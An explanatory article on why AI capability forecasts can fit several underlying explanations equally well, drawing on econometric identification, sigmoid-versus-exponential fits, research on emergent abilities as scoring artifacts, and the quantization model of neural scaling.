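# Observational equivalence in forecasting AI capabilities

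## Why one curve can fit several explanations

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they give the data collected so far the same probability, or so nearly the same that the data cannot distinguish them. This matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because most of them extend a measured trend, and several underlying processes can produce the same trend up to today but different trends afterwards. A close fit to past data is then no reason to prefer one forecast to another that fits equally well.

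To train a language model, developers feed it text and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts the next piece of text better. The loss is the average error of these predictions, usually calculated as the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Developers also measure loss on text that they kept out of training, since a model can memorise its training text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Over wide ranges, loss falls as training compute C increases, roughly following a formula called a scaling law, loss = c + aC^(−b), where a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate from past training runs.

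Loss is a poor measure of what an AI model can do for a user or an attacker, so researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, converts results on its tasks into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Other researchers combine many benchmarks into one scale of latent ability, an unobserved quantity that they infer from which tasks each AI model passes and fails.

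Extrapolating a trend means fitting a curve to such measurements and reading off its value at a later date. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the best AI models gained 0.55 units a year on a common scale, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and extending the line gives about 4.4 units in October 2028. Applied in September 2024, the same method would have been fairly accurate over the short period that followed, slightly underestimating progress. The paper acknowledges that AI systems could speed up the trend by contributing to AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. According to the review, agreement between independent trends offers some reassurance. But trends in compute, scores and time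 horizons may share causes, in which case they can agree for years and then all change at the same time.

### Observational equivalence and identification

Economists met this problem when they tried to estimate demand curves from market data. In an early example from 1915, Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really the supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand (Lewbel, 2018, *The Identification Zoo*).

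The economist Tjalling Koopmans worked through a general version. In each period, the price and quantity in a market lie where a demand line crosses a supply line, and the economist observes only the crossing points. Both lines shift for reasons nobody records, so the points form a cloud. Any downward slope for demand and any upward slope for supply can reproduce the cloud exactly, because two lines with those slopes can be drawn through every point. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagined a prankster who adds two thirds of the true demand equation to one third of the true supply equation and calls the sum the demand equation. All data that satisfy the true equations also satisfy the false one, so as long as the slopes keep the right signs, no number of observations can show that it is false.

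Data on something that shifts only the supply line can reveal the demand line. Suppose rainfall affects how much farmers supply but not how much buyers want at a given price. Rain then moves the supply line while the demand line stays put, so the crossing points trace the demand line. This works only if rainfall really does affect supply and leaves demand alone. The second assumption has to come from knowledge of the market, because prices and quantities alone cannot establish it.

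Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, gave the formal definition. Write P(D | A) for the probability that explanation A gives to a data set D. Explanations A and B are observationally equivalent if

P(D | A) = P(D | B) for every possible data set D of the kind collected.

An explanation is identifiable if no other candidate is equivalent to it. This depends on both the kind of data, such as prices alone or prices with rainfall records, and the list of candidates. A researcher can make any explanation identifiable by striking enough candidates off the list, so Koopmans and Reiersol insisted that the list be based on prior knowledge of the subject rather than the wish for an identifiable answer.

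The likelihood ratio, P(D | A) / P(D | B), measures how much a data set D should shift someone's belief between explanations A and B. Their odds after seeing the data should equal their odds before, multiplied by the ratio. For equivalent explanations the ratio is 1 for any data, so someone who thought A twice as likely as B beforehand should still think so afterwards.

According to Koopmans, a forecaster who knows how past observations were distributed can predict the next value without explaining it, as long as the process behind the observations stays the same. Once part of that process changes, the forecaster has to work out what the change does, which requires knowing the parts separately.

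Suppose an AI ability score has risen by one unit a year for five years, while training compute grew by the same factor every year. Under explanation A, the whole gain comes from compute. Under explanation B, half comes from compute and half from training methods that improve at a steady rate. A and B give every past score the same probability, and they also make the same forecasts if compute keeps growing at its old pace. If compute stops growing, the score stops rising under A but still rises by half a unit a year under B. Another five years of the same series would not help to choose between them. Comparing AI models from a single year, built with the same methods but different amounts of compute, would help, as rainfall does in the market example.

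In the strict form of the problem, the two explanations give the same probabilities for the data. In the practical form, the probabilities differ, but the likelihood ratio stays near 1 at the available sample size. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for equations of growth and epidemics, between structural identifiability, which concerns ideal, noise-free data, and practical identifiability, which concerns the data at hand. If each new independent observation adds δ, on average, to the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, a ratio of 20 to 1 takes about 3/δ observations, or 3,000 when δ = 0.001. More data of the same kind can solve only the practical form, because δ = 0 in the strict form.

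In a small sample, an almost unidentifiable case can be hard to tell apart from an exactly unidentifiable one. Lewbel quotes a 1983 conjecture by the econometrician Denis Sargan that the two behave much alike in finite samples. AI forecasters often have a few dozen data points or fewer.

### An exponential and a logistic curve

The standard example compares growth without a ceiling to growth with one. Let E = E₀e^(kt) be an exponential curve, which starts at E₀ and grows at the rate k. The matching logistic curve, with ceiling K, is

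Y = E / (1 + E/K).

The logistic curve Y solves the equation dY/dt = kY(1 − Y/K). While Y is small next to K, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is nearly dY/dt = kY, which is exponential growth. The exponential E that the logistic approaches at early times is exactly 1 + E/K times the logistic.

| Exponential (multiple of K) | Doublings since E = 0.05K | Logistic (multiple of K) | Exponential ÷ logistic |
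|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.167 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 0.909 | 11 |

When the exponential E reaches 5% of the logistic's ceiling K, the logistic is less than 5% below the exponential. Fewer than eight doublings later, the exponential is 11 times the logistic. If the exponential doubles every six months, this takes less than four years.

Ordinary measurement noise hides the early gap. Suppose a forecaster measures the quantity once per doubling, eight times in all, with a random error of about 20% each time and the last measurement at E = 0.05K. Even if the forecaster knows E₀ and k in advance, the typical likelihood ratio in favour of the true curve is only 1.04. In practice the forecaster must estimate both from the same eight points. A slightly slower exponential then fits closely enough to remove most of the gap, and the ratio drops to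 about 1.007. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 440 repetitions of the whole series. Measuring further along the curve helps far more than repetition. Four more doublings, to E = 0.8K, bring the typical ratio to about 6, and a fifth, which carries the series past the logistic's midpoint, brings it above 100.

These figures compare the exponential with a curve that has one particular ceiling. Data can rule out ceilings close to the present level, but if the ceiling can be anywhere, some higher one will always fit about as well as the exponential.

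Measurements of AI have this kind of noise. When METR (2026) re-estimated time horizons on a larger set of tasks, the estimates changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise during a run. The larger set has 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more. That is over twice as many long tasks as before, but the recent end of the curve, where a ceiling would first appear, still depends on few tasks.

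In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) tested how well early data determine the ceiling of a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. They drew five noisy points from the rising part of a logistic curve whose ceiling was 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The closeness of these averages to the true ceiling overstates the method's accuracy. The method started by giving equal weight to every ceiling between 0 and 2, so an estimate that ignored the five points would have been exactly 1.

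In the simulations by Karami and colleagues, early data were less informative. For a logistic-type curve of epidemic growth, the final size was the least certain of the quantities they estimated, and its uncertainty fell sharply only once the data extended past the peak in new cases. With noisier counts, the uncertainty could rise for a while as the curve began to bend.

Early fits also tend to underestimate future growth. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow, and larger errors in the data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues likewise describe a bias towards placing the turning point near the present. They suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows sharply from the start. They cite peak oil as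 a warning. In 1956 M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production kept rising.

The equivalence described so far is the practical form, because three noise-free points are enough to determine a curve if it is logistic. But Sandberg and colleagues also constructed a family of sigmoids that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow down. Below that level, even infinitely many perfect measurements cannot distinguish one ceiling from another. In a more realistic example, they simulated two epidemics, each in a population divided 10 to 90 between two groups. Immunity and incubation times differ between the epidemics, yet the case counts match for 18 days and then diverge widely. A logistic fit to those 18 days would still give a definite ceiling,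 but only because of the choice of formula.

AI forecasters already disagree in this way. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fit a sigmoid to METR's data and place its inflection point in the past. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports four trend shapes that fit about equally well but lead to different dates.

### The chain from inputs to danger

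A forecast of dangerous AI seldom rests on a single curve. It runs through a chain:

inputs to training → loss → chance of success on a task → benchmark score → trend over time → danger in the world

Each link can have a different failure mechanism, meaning a process that makes an extrapolated trend go wrong. A change at one link can also offset a change at another. A forecaster who records only release dates and benchmark scores sees the combined effect of several links. If loss starts to fall more slowly while each further drop in loss raises task success by more than before, the trend in scores may stay just as straight.

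Scaling laws describe the link from inputs to loss. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. Loss is an average over an enormous variety of text, so it can fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill abruptly.

An AI model may be able to learn an ability only once its scale, training data or loss passes a threshold. A smooth loss curve does not show whether such a threshold lies ahead. Two training runs can also end with different abilities by chance, even if they differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

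The scoring rule then converts success into a benchmark score, and an all-or-nothing rule can make steady improvement look like a jump. One side of the dispute over emergent abilities attributes them to this effect. These abilities are absent in smaller AI models, present in larger ones, and cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Scores flatten near the top of the scale because the best AI models already solve nearly all of the benchmark, so continued improvement can look like a stall. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

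A plot of scores against release dates uses the date as a proxy for whatever drives progress, such as spending on compute, better training methods, or a single innovation that may bring a one-time gain or a lasting change of pace. The fit holds only while these drivers keep changing together as they did before.

Finally, the same trend in scores can fit different levels of real-world danger. Scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out what an AI model can do, so weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. A high score can overstate a model's real-world ability if the test tasks are tidier than real ones. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, calls this an "evaluation gap" and concludes that benchmark results alone "cannot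 reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The harm from a given ability also depends on who gets access to it and what defences they meet, which benchmark scores don't measure.

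## How a scoring rule can turn gradual improvement into a jump

Some benchmark scores stay near chance across a series of AI models and then rise steeply. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted them.

One of their curves plots scores on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a version with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. For three-digit addition alone, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti,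 Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports accuracies of 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

Experts misinterpreted flat curves at the time. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the training compute and none of the architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

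Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring contributed to the jumps. If a long answer earns credit only when every part is right, small improvements can build up for a long time before the score rises. They checked six emergent tasks and found that the loss on the correct answer was improving even in LaMDA models whose scores were still at chance. But they could not tell from this why the scores jumped, or at what scale the next jump would come.

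### From a smooth loss to a steep score

The suspicion became a formula in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that the loss on each correct token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following a power law:

loss = (N/c)^(−a), where a and c are positive constants.

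Loss is −log p, so the chance that the AI model produces the correct token is p = e^(−loss). This rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and that the benchmark gives one point if all L are correct and none otherwise. If mistakes at different tokens are independent, the chance of scoring the point is p multiplied by itself L times:

accuracy ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss).

For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these scores:

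| Chance of each correct token, p | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely correct, p¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than three percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. The average number of wrong tokens falls by two each time, so a metric that counted wrong tokens would show steady progress.

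The formula p^L assumes that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. If an AI model tends to get whole answers right or whole answers wrong, its accuracy is higher than p^L. In the extreme case where every answer is entirely right or entirely wrong, accuracy equals p regardless of the answer's length, and the scoring rule no longer turns gradual improvement into a jump.

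A small test flattens the early part of the curve further. An AI model that gets half of the tokens right, and so has a true success rate of about 0.1%, will get every question wrong on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, because 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90. A score of zero is only about 1.1 times as likely from an AI model with no ability at all. The model with the 0.1% success rate would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of getting at least one right. Tests in the emergence literature were often far smaller. One task that Wei and colleagues examined had 32 questions, so each was worth about three percentage points.

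Gaps in size between AI models add to the impression of a jump. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query went from 6.7 billion parameters straight to 175 billion. Almost any improvement over that 26-fold increase will look abrupt on a plot with no points in between.

### Three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the explanation on arithmetic. They had four GPT-3 models, the smallest with 350 million parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. Under all-or-nothing marking, the scores for answers of four or five digits jumped. The researchers then marked the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. Under this measure, performance improved smoothly. Only the marking had changed, so the difference between the two curves cannot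 have come from the models.

On a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

Berti and colleagues object that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. For example, 4237 plus 5487 is 9724, so an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also object to the logarithmic axis on which Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy for the larger test. On that axis a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks gentle, although most people would call it a jump.

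The second objection is right about the size of the rise, but it doesn't count against the formula, which also gives a steep rise on an ordinary axis. The logarithmic axis is still useful because it shows that the small models' scores were above zero and already climbing, which a forecaster could have used. Berti and colleagues also object that the 2023 paper says the data "qualitatively" match the formula but gives no error bounds or statistical test. This objection seems more serious for a forecaster, because a similar shape doesn't show how well the formula would have predicted the largest model's score.

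The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks. If jumps came from the AI models, they should appear under most reasonable metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under either exact string match, which gives no partial credit, or multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the AI model puts the highest probability on the right option. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks that showed no jump also used these two metrics. Chance may also have produced some of the jumps, since 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families of AI models give 88,000 combinations.

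The count of 5 metrics depends on what qualifies as a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the difference between the best and worst scores by the typical step from one model size to the next and, according to Berti and colleagues, required a result above 100. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successive models would get only 8.5, because the difference is 85 points and the typical step is 10.

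BIG-Bench publishes LaMDA's outputs, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them in their 2023 paper. When they replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. With two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives the right option, so it changes gradually when that probability does. By Berti and colleagues' count, this check covered only three tasks.

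Wei and colleagues found an apparent counterexample in three BIG-Bench tasks, where the jump appeared under every metric available, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for matching words and phrases. But these two metrics are also steep. BLEU gives zero to an answer that shares no run of four tokens with the reference, and in Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations a slight increase in errors per token made both scores fall sharply. Jason Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that the loss on one of the three tasks, transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, has a large kink that breaks its earlier trend. This is better evidence because no choice of scoring rule explains a kink in the loss.

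In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of reconstructions with an error below a fixed cutoff jumped. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only for classifying every character in a set correctly.

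The vision experiments show that a scoring rule alone can produce a jump, but they cannot show that this is what happened in language models. In Zhao's general case, an underlying score rises in proportion to the logarithm of scale, and a benchmark records only whether that score is above a cutoff. The benchmark result then goes from 0 to 1 at a single scale, although the underlying score rises smoothly.

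### When only the right answer counts

Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but doubts that this matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but any credit for it would be arbitrary and would be weak evidence of whether the AI model can add. He argues that a smooth metric would be valuable if forecasters could use it to predict the exact-match score, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence of a metric that allowed this.

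The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* gives the related example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle increases sharply. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle because they involve a chain of steps in which one mistake can ruin the result.

For such tasks, p^L is the actual chance of success, not just an effect of the scoring rule. Suppose that a cyberattack takes ten steps and that any failed step ends it. If an AI model's chance of success at each step rises from 0.7 to 0.9, its chance of completing the attack rises from about 1 in 35 to more than 1 in 3. The danger jumps without any abrupt change inside the model. If the attacker can retry failed steps, the chance of completing the attack starts higher and rises less steeply.

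So if the artifact explanation is good news, it is mainly good news for forecasting. Stanford HAI's news article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes Rylan Schaeffer as saying that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The research paper is more cautious. It says that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and explicitly leaves open that language models can have real ones.

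Predicting a jump also requires measuring the right p in advance. *Emergent abilities and grokking* notes that people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before anyone has solved it. A forecaster can therefore know the next AI model's overall loss precisely without knowing which new tasks it will solve.

### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to predict

Later work on multiple-choice tests showed that a smooth metric is not always predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the calculation from loss to accuracy step by step, using five families of AI models and twelve benchmarks.

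The calculation starts with the log-probability that the AI model assigns to the text of the right option, out of everything it could have written. Exponentiating this gives a probability, and dividing that probability by the total for all the listed options gives the right option's share. Accuracy is 1 if the right option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

For each question, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between each quantity and training compute. This correlation is 1 if the quantity rises with every increase in compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Exponentiating it made no difference, since that preserves the order. Dividing the resulting probability by the total for all options reduced the figure to about 40%. The figure was about the same for the Brier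 score and lower for accuracy. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

The damage comes from the wrong options. Suppose that two AI models give the following probabilities to the four options of one question:

| AI model | Right option | Wrong options | Right option's share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 40% | 1 |
| Larger | 0.04 | 0.05, 0.005, 0.005 | 40% | 0 |

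The larger model gives the right option twice the probability that the smaller one does, but it gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option rose even more. A forecaster who had predicted the right option's probability of 0.04 exactly still wouldn't know whether the model answers the question correctly. Larger AI models tend to give more probability to both right and wrong options. For a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

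A forecaster also cannot rely on these variations to cancel out over many questions, because whether a shift from one wrong option to another changes the score depends on how close each was to the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues therefore suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option of every question, though they leave open whether such trends would extrapolate. Their result also qualifies the 2023 paper, in which replacing accuracy with the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps. That replacement does not restore the close link with compute that the log-probability had.

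### Measuring very small success rates

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the all-or-nothing score but measured success rates more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has an AI model answer the same question repeatedly until it has succeeded r times, where r is usually 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per question, the method can detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which are far too low for an ordinary test to pick up.

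The formula for all-or-nothing scores then becomes a forecasting tool. If accuracy = e^(−L × loss) and the loss is a power law in N, then

log(−log(accuracy)) = constant − a log N.

On these axes the success rate follows a straight line. The length of the answer affects only the constant, so it shifts the line without bending it.

For three-digit addition, a straight line on these axes through the scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion predicts about 72% at 175 billion. The actual score was 80%. A line through the same two points on an ordinary plot of accuracy against the logarithm of size predicts about 32%. The 1% is rounded, and a true score between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the first prediction anywhere from 63% to 81%. This is one case, calculated after the fact, but it shows that two low scores were enough to roughly predict a jump that looks unpredictable on the usual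 plot.

To test the line, Hu and colleagues trained two series of AI models on different mixtures of code and text, fitted it to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. They made one set of predictions from a single fit to the average score and another from a separate fit for each question. Where successes were too rare for the separate fits, they also used the loss on the correct answer.

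| Task | Actual success rate | Predicted from separate fits | Error | Predicted from a single fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing, series 1 | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% | 6.550% | 9% |
| Code writing, series 2 | 4.279% | 4.402% | 3% | 5.191% | 21% |
| Date understanding | 0.346% | 0.352% | 2% | 0.377% | 9% |
| Guessing films from emojis | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% | 0.238% | 9% |

The 0.05% error in the first row, which the paper's summary highlights, is the best of the eight and is probably partly luck. An error of 10% or 20% would still be good for a success rate that would show up as zero on most tests. The film task is a standard example of an emergent ability. These results partly meet Wei's challenge, because the separate fits used loss, which changes smoothly, to help predict an exact score.

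However, the extrapolation reached only to a model 1.6 times the size of the largest one in the fit. Hu and colleagues also designed the method for tasks on which random guessing almost never succeeds. On a four-option test, the 25% success rate from guessing hides the small differences that PassUntil is meant to measure.

### Improvement that speeds up

Hu and colleagues then tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which an AI model must pick up an unusual pattern, such as an odd date format, from a few examples in the prompt. On five of them, success improved faster and faster relative to the straight line as the models grew, which the researchers call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few data points to judge the shape of the trend.

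All-or-nothing scoring of many steps cannot produce this acceleration if the loss on each step follows a power law. When all the steps improve at the same rate, the line is straight. When they improve at different rates, Hu and colleagues prove that the line bends towards slower progress. The easy steps soon stop affecting the result, and the slowest-improving step eventually limits overall progress.

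They suggest instead that an AI model contains several internal mechanisms, or circuits, that can each solve the task, and that the best one determines the result. Suppose that one circuit starts ahead but improves slowly with scale, while another starts far behind and improves fast. Success then rises slowly until the second circuit overtakes the first, and faster after that. A combination of two such circuits fitted the data better than a single straight line, but this was to be expected because it has more constants to adjust. The researchers describe their check of the idea as superficial, and with 20 questions per task, the evidence for the bend is also fairly weak.

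If the idea is right, PassUntil has the same weakness as any extrapolation, because the data may contain almost no trace of the fast circuit while the slow one is ahead. Two series of AI models could then follow the same line of small success rates, but only one would later accelerate.

### Later forecasting methods

Researchers have since fitted similar formulas to larger AI models. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted −log(accuracy) as a power law in training compute and predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any in the fit. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the worst, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6.

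These predictions look better than the 2024 results on multiple choice would suggest, probably in part because Krajewski and colleagues predicted averages over whole benchmarks and built all their models similarly. They also excluded from the fit any model that scored within five points of chance, because such scores were noisy. The fit therefore starts after an ability has appeared and is little help in predicting when the next one will. A more flexible formula, with a break in the trend, had an average error of 2.5 points. The data over this range hardly distinguish a single trend from a broken one.

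The number of attempts that a benchmark allows can also change where success appears to level off. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) had a family of open AI models attempt school mathematics problems up to thousands of times each. Their formula for −log(success rate) includes a constant that does not shrink as compute increases. For a single attempt, the fitted constant was about 2, which implies that success levels off at about 14%. When a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeded, the constant was close to zero, which implies almost no ceiling. The AI models and the problems were the same in both cases, so a forecaster who saw only the single-attempt scores could have mistaken an effect of the scoring for a limit on ability.

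In the same study, forecasts from compute were reliable only when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Fits based on the probability of a written reference solution were more stable, and their constants hardly changed even when the researchers used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. But these fits did not give more accurate predictions overall.

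Average loss on training text is a much weaker guide to success on a question than loss on the answer. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a fit from training loss scored 0.58 at telling successes from failures, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A small network that read the AI model's internal activity scored 0.79. The 0.58 is weak evidence against the artifact explanation, because p depends on the loss on the answer's own tokens, and one average over all training text cannot show which questions an AI model will get right. The paper nevertheless treats the 0.58 as support for emergence. Newer methods try to narrow the gap between loss and task performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one, rBridge, which uses a much stronger model's reasoning to weight a small model's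 loss on a task.

### What would refute the artifact explanation

A steep rise in a benchmark score is not enough to establish that the scoring rule caused it, because a hidden threshold in the AI model would also produce a steep rise. The two explanations differ in whether the model's underlying performance improves gradually or suddenly.

If scoring alone causes a jump, the loss on the correct answer should continue its earlier trend while the score rises sharply. Accuracy should also fall with answer length as predicted. For example, an AI model that gets 1% of ten-token answers right should get about 10% of five-token answers right, if the tokens are equally hard and the errors are independent. Smaller models should also succeed occasionally, at rates that extrapolate to the later score. If a fit gives a small model a success rate of 1 in 10,000 on some question, the chance of 100,000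 failures in a row is about 0.005%, so a run that long would be strong evidence against the fit.

A kink in the loss refutes the scoring-rule explanation for the ability being measured. A line that bends towards faster progress on Hu and colleagues' axes also refutes it, unless the loss on single tokens is itself falling faster. In that case, the AI model really is changing faster and the scoring rule is not the cause. The kink in the loss for phonetic transliteration shows that the explanation does not cover every case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, reaches the same conclusion, citing several studies that found sharp transitions in continuous metrics and within single training runs.

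Forecasters therefore have to check each ability separately, and they often lack the data to do so. They need either the probabilities an AI model assigns to possible answers or enough access to sample the model thousands of times. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues had neither for PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, three of the model families in which others had reported jumps.

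## How many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth loss curve

A smooth loss curve can also hide real jumps, because the average loss may fall steadily while an AI model learns thousands of separate skills, each all at once. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a theory that also yields the power law in scaling laws.

### Skills learned whole, in order of use

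In this theory, predicting text depends on many separate skills and facts, such as adding numbers or continuing a numbered list. An AI model either has learned a given skill or has not. Training adds skills in order of how much they improve prediction, so a larger model knows everything a smaller one knows, and more. Michaud and colleagues call the skills quanta, after the discrete packets of energy in physics, and call the assumptions together the quantization hypothesis.

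The last assumption concerns frequency. The k-th skill helps with a randomly chosen prediction with probability

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive constant. The term ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the simplest version, each prediction relies on one skill. The loss on that prediction is b before the AI model has the skill and a afterwards. An AI model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

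L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity, which is n^(−α)/α, approximates the sum over the missing skills. This gives

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) × n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1)),

so the loss above the floor a is a power law in the number of skills. Several other assumptions about how much each skill helps also lead to exact or approximate power laws.

Nobody can count the skills in a language model directly, so the theory has to connect n to quantities developers control. If each skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for about N/C skills, and its loss above the floor falls as N^(−α).

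For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that an AI model learns a skill only if its training set contains at least τ examples that use it. Out of D examples, about D × p_k use skill k, so the last skill to be learned is the one for which D × p_n = τ. It follows that n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Writing α_N for the exponent for parameters and α_D for the exponent for data, the theory predicts

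α_D = α_N / (α_N + 1).

Longer training has the same exponent as more data, provided that a skill used half as often takes twice as long to learn.

### What one skill does to the average

Learning the k-th skill lowers the average loss by p_k times b − a, the gap between knowing nothing and knowing everything. For α = 0.4, the value in Michaud and colleagues' main experiment, the formula gives these figures:

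| Skill learned | Fall in average loss (share of the gap) | Loss left above the floor (share of the gap) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 32% | 68% |
| 10th | 1.3% | 31% |
| 100th | 0.05% | 13% |
| 1,000th | 0.002% | 5% |
| 10,000th | 0.00008% | 2% |

Learning the 1,000th skill removes only 0.04% of the loss that remains by then, but on the predictions that need the skill, the loss falls from b to a. In a test on 10 million tokens, about 200 would need it. A tester who knew which tokens these were would see an obvious drop in loss on them, while the overall average would hardly move. A model could therefore gain a dangerous skill without a visible change in its loss curve.

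The curve also doesn't show which skill comes next. In this theory, the average loss depends on how often each skill is useful, not on what the skill is. If a harmless skill and a dangerous one swapped places in the list, every point on the loss curve would stay the same. The two orderings are observationally equivalent in the strict sense, so more measurements of average loss would not distinguish them.

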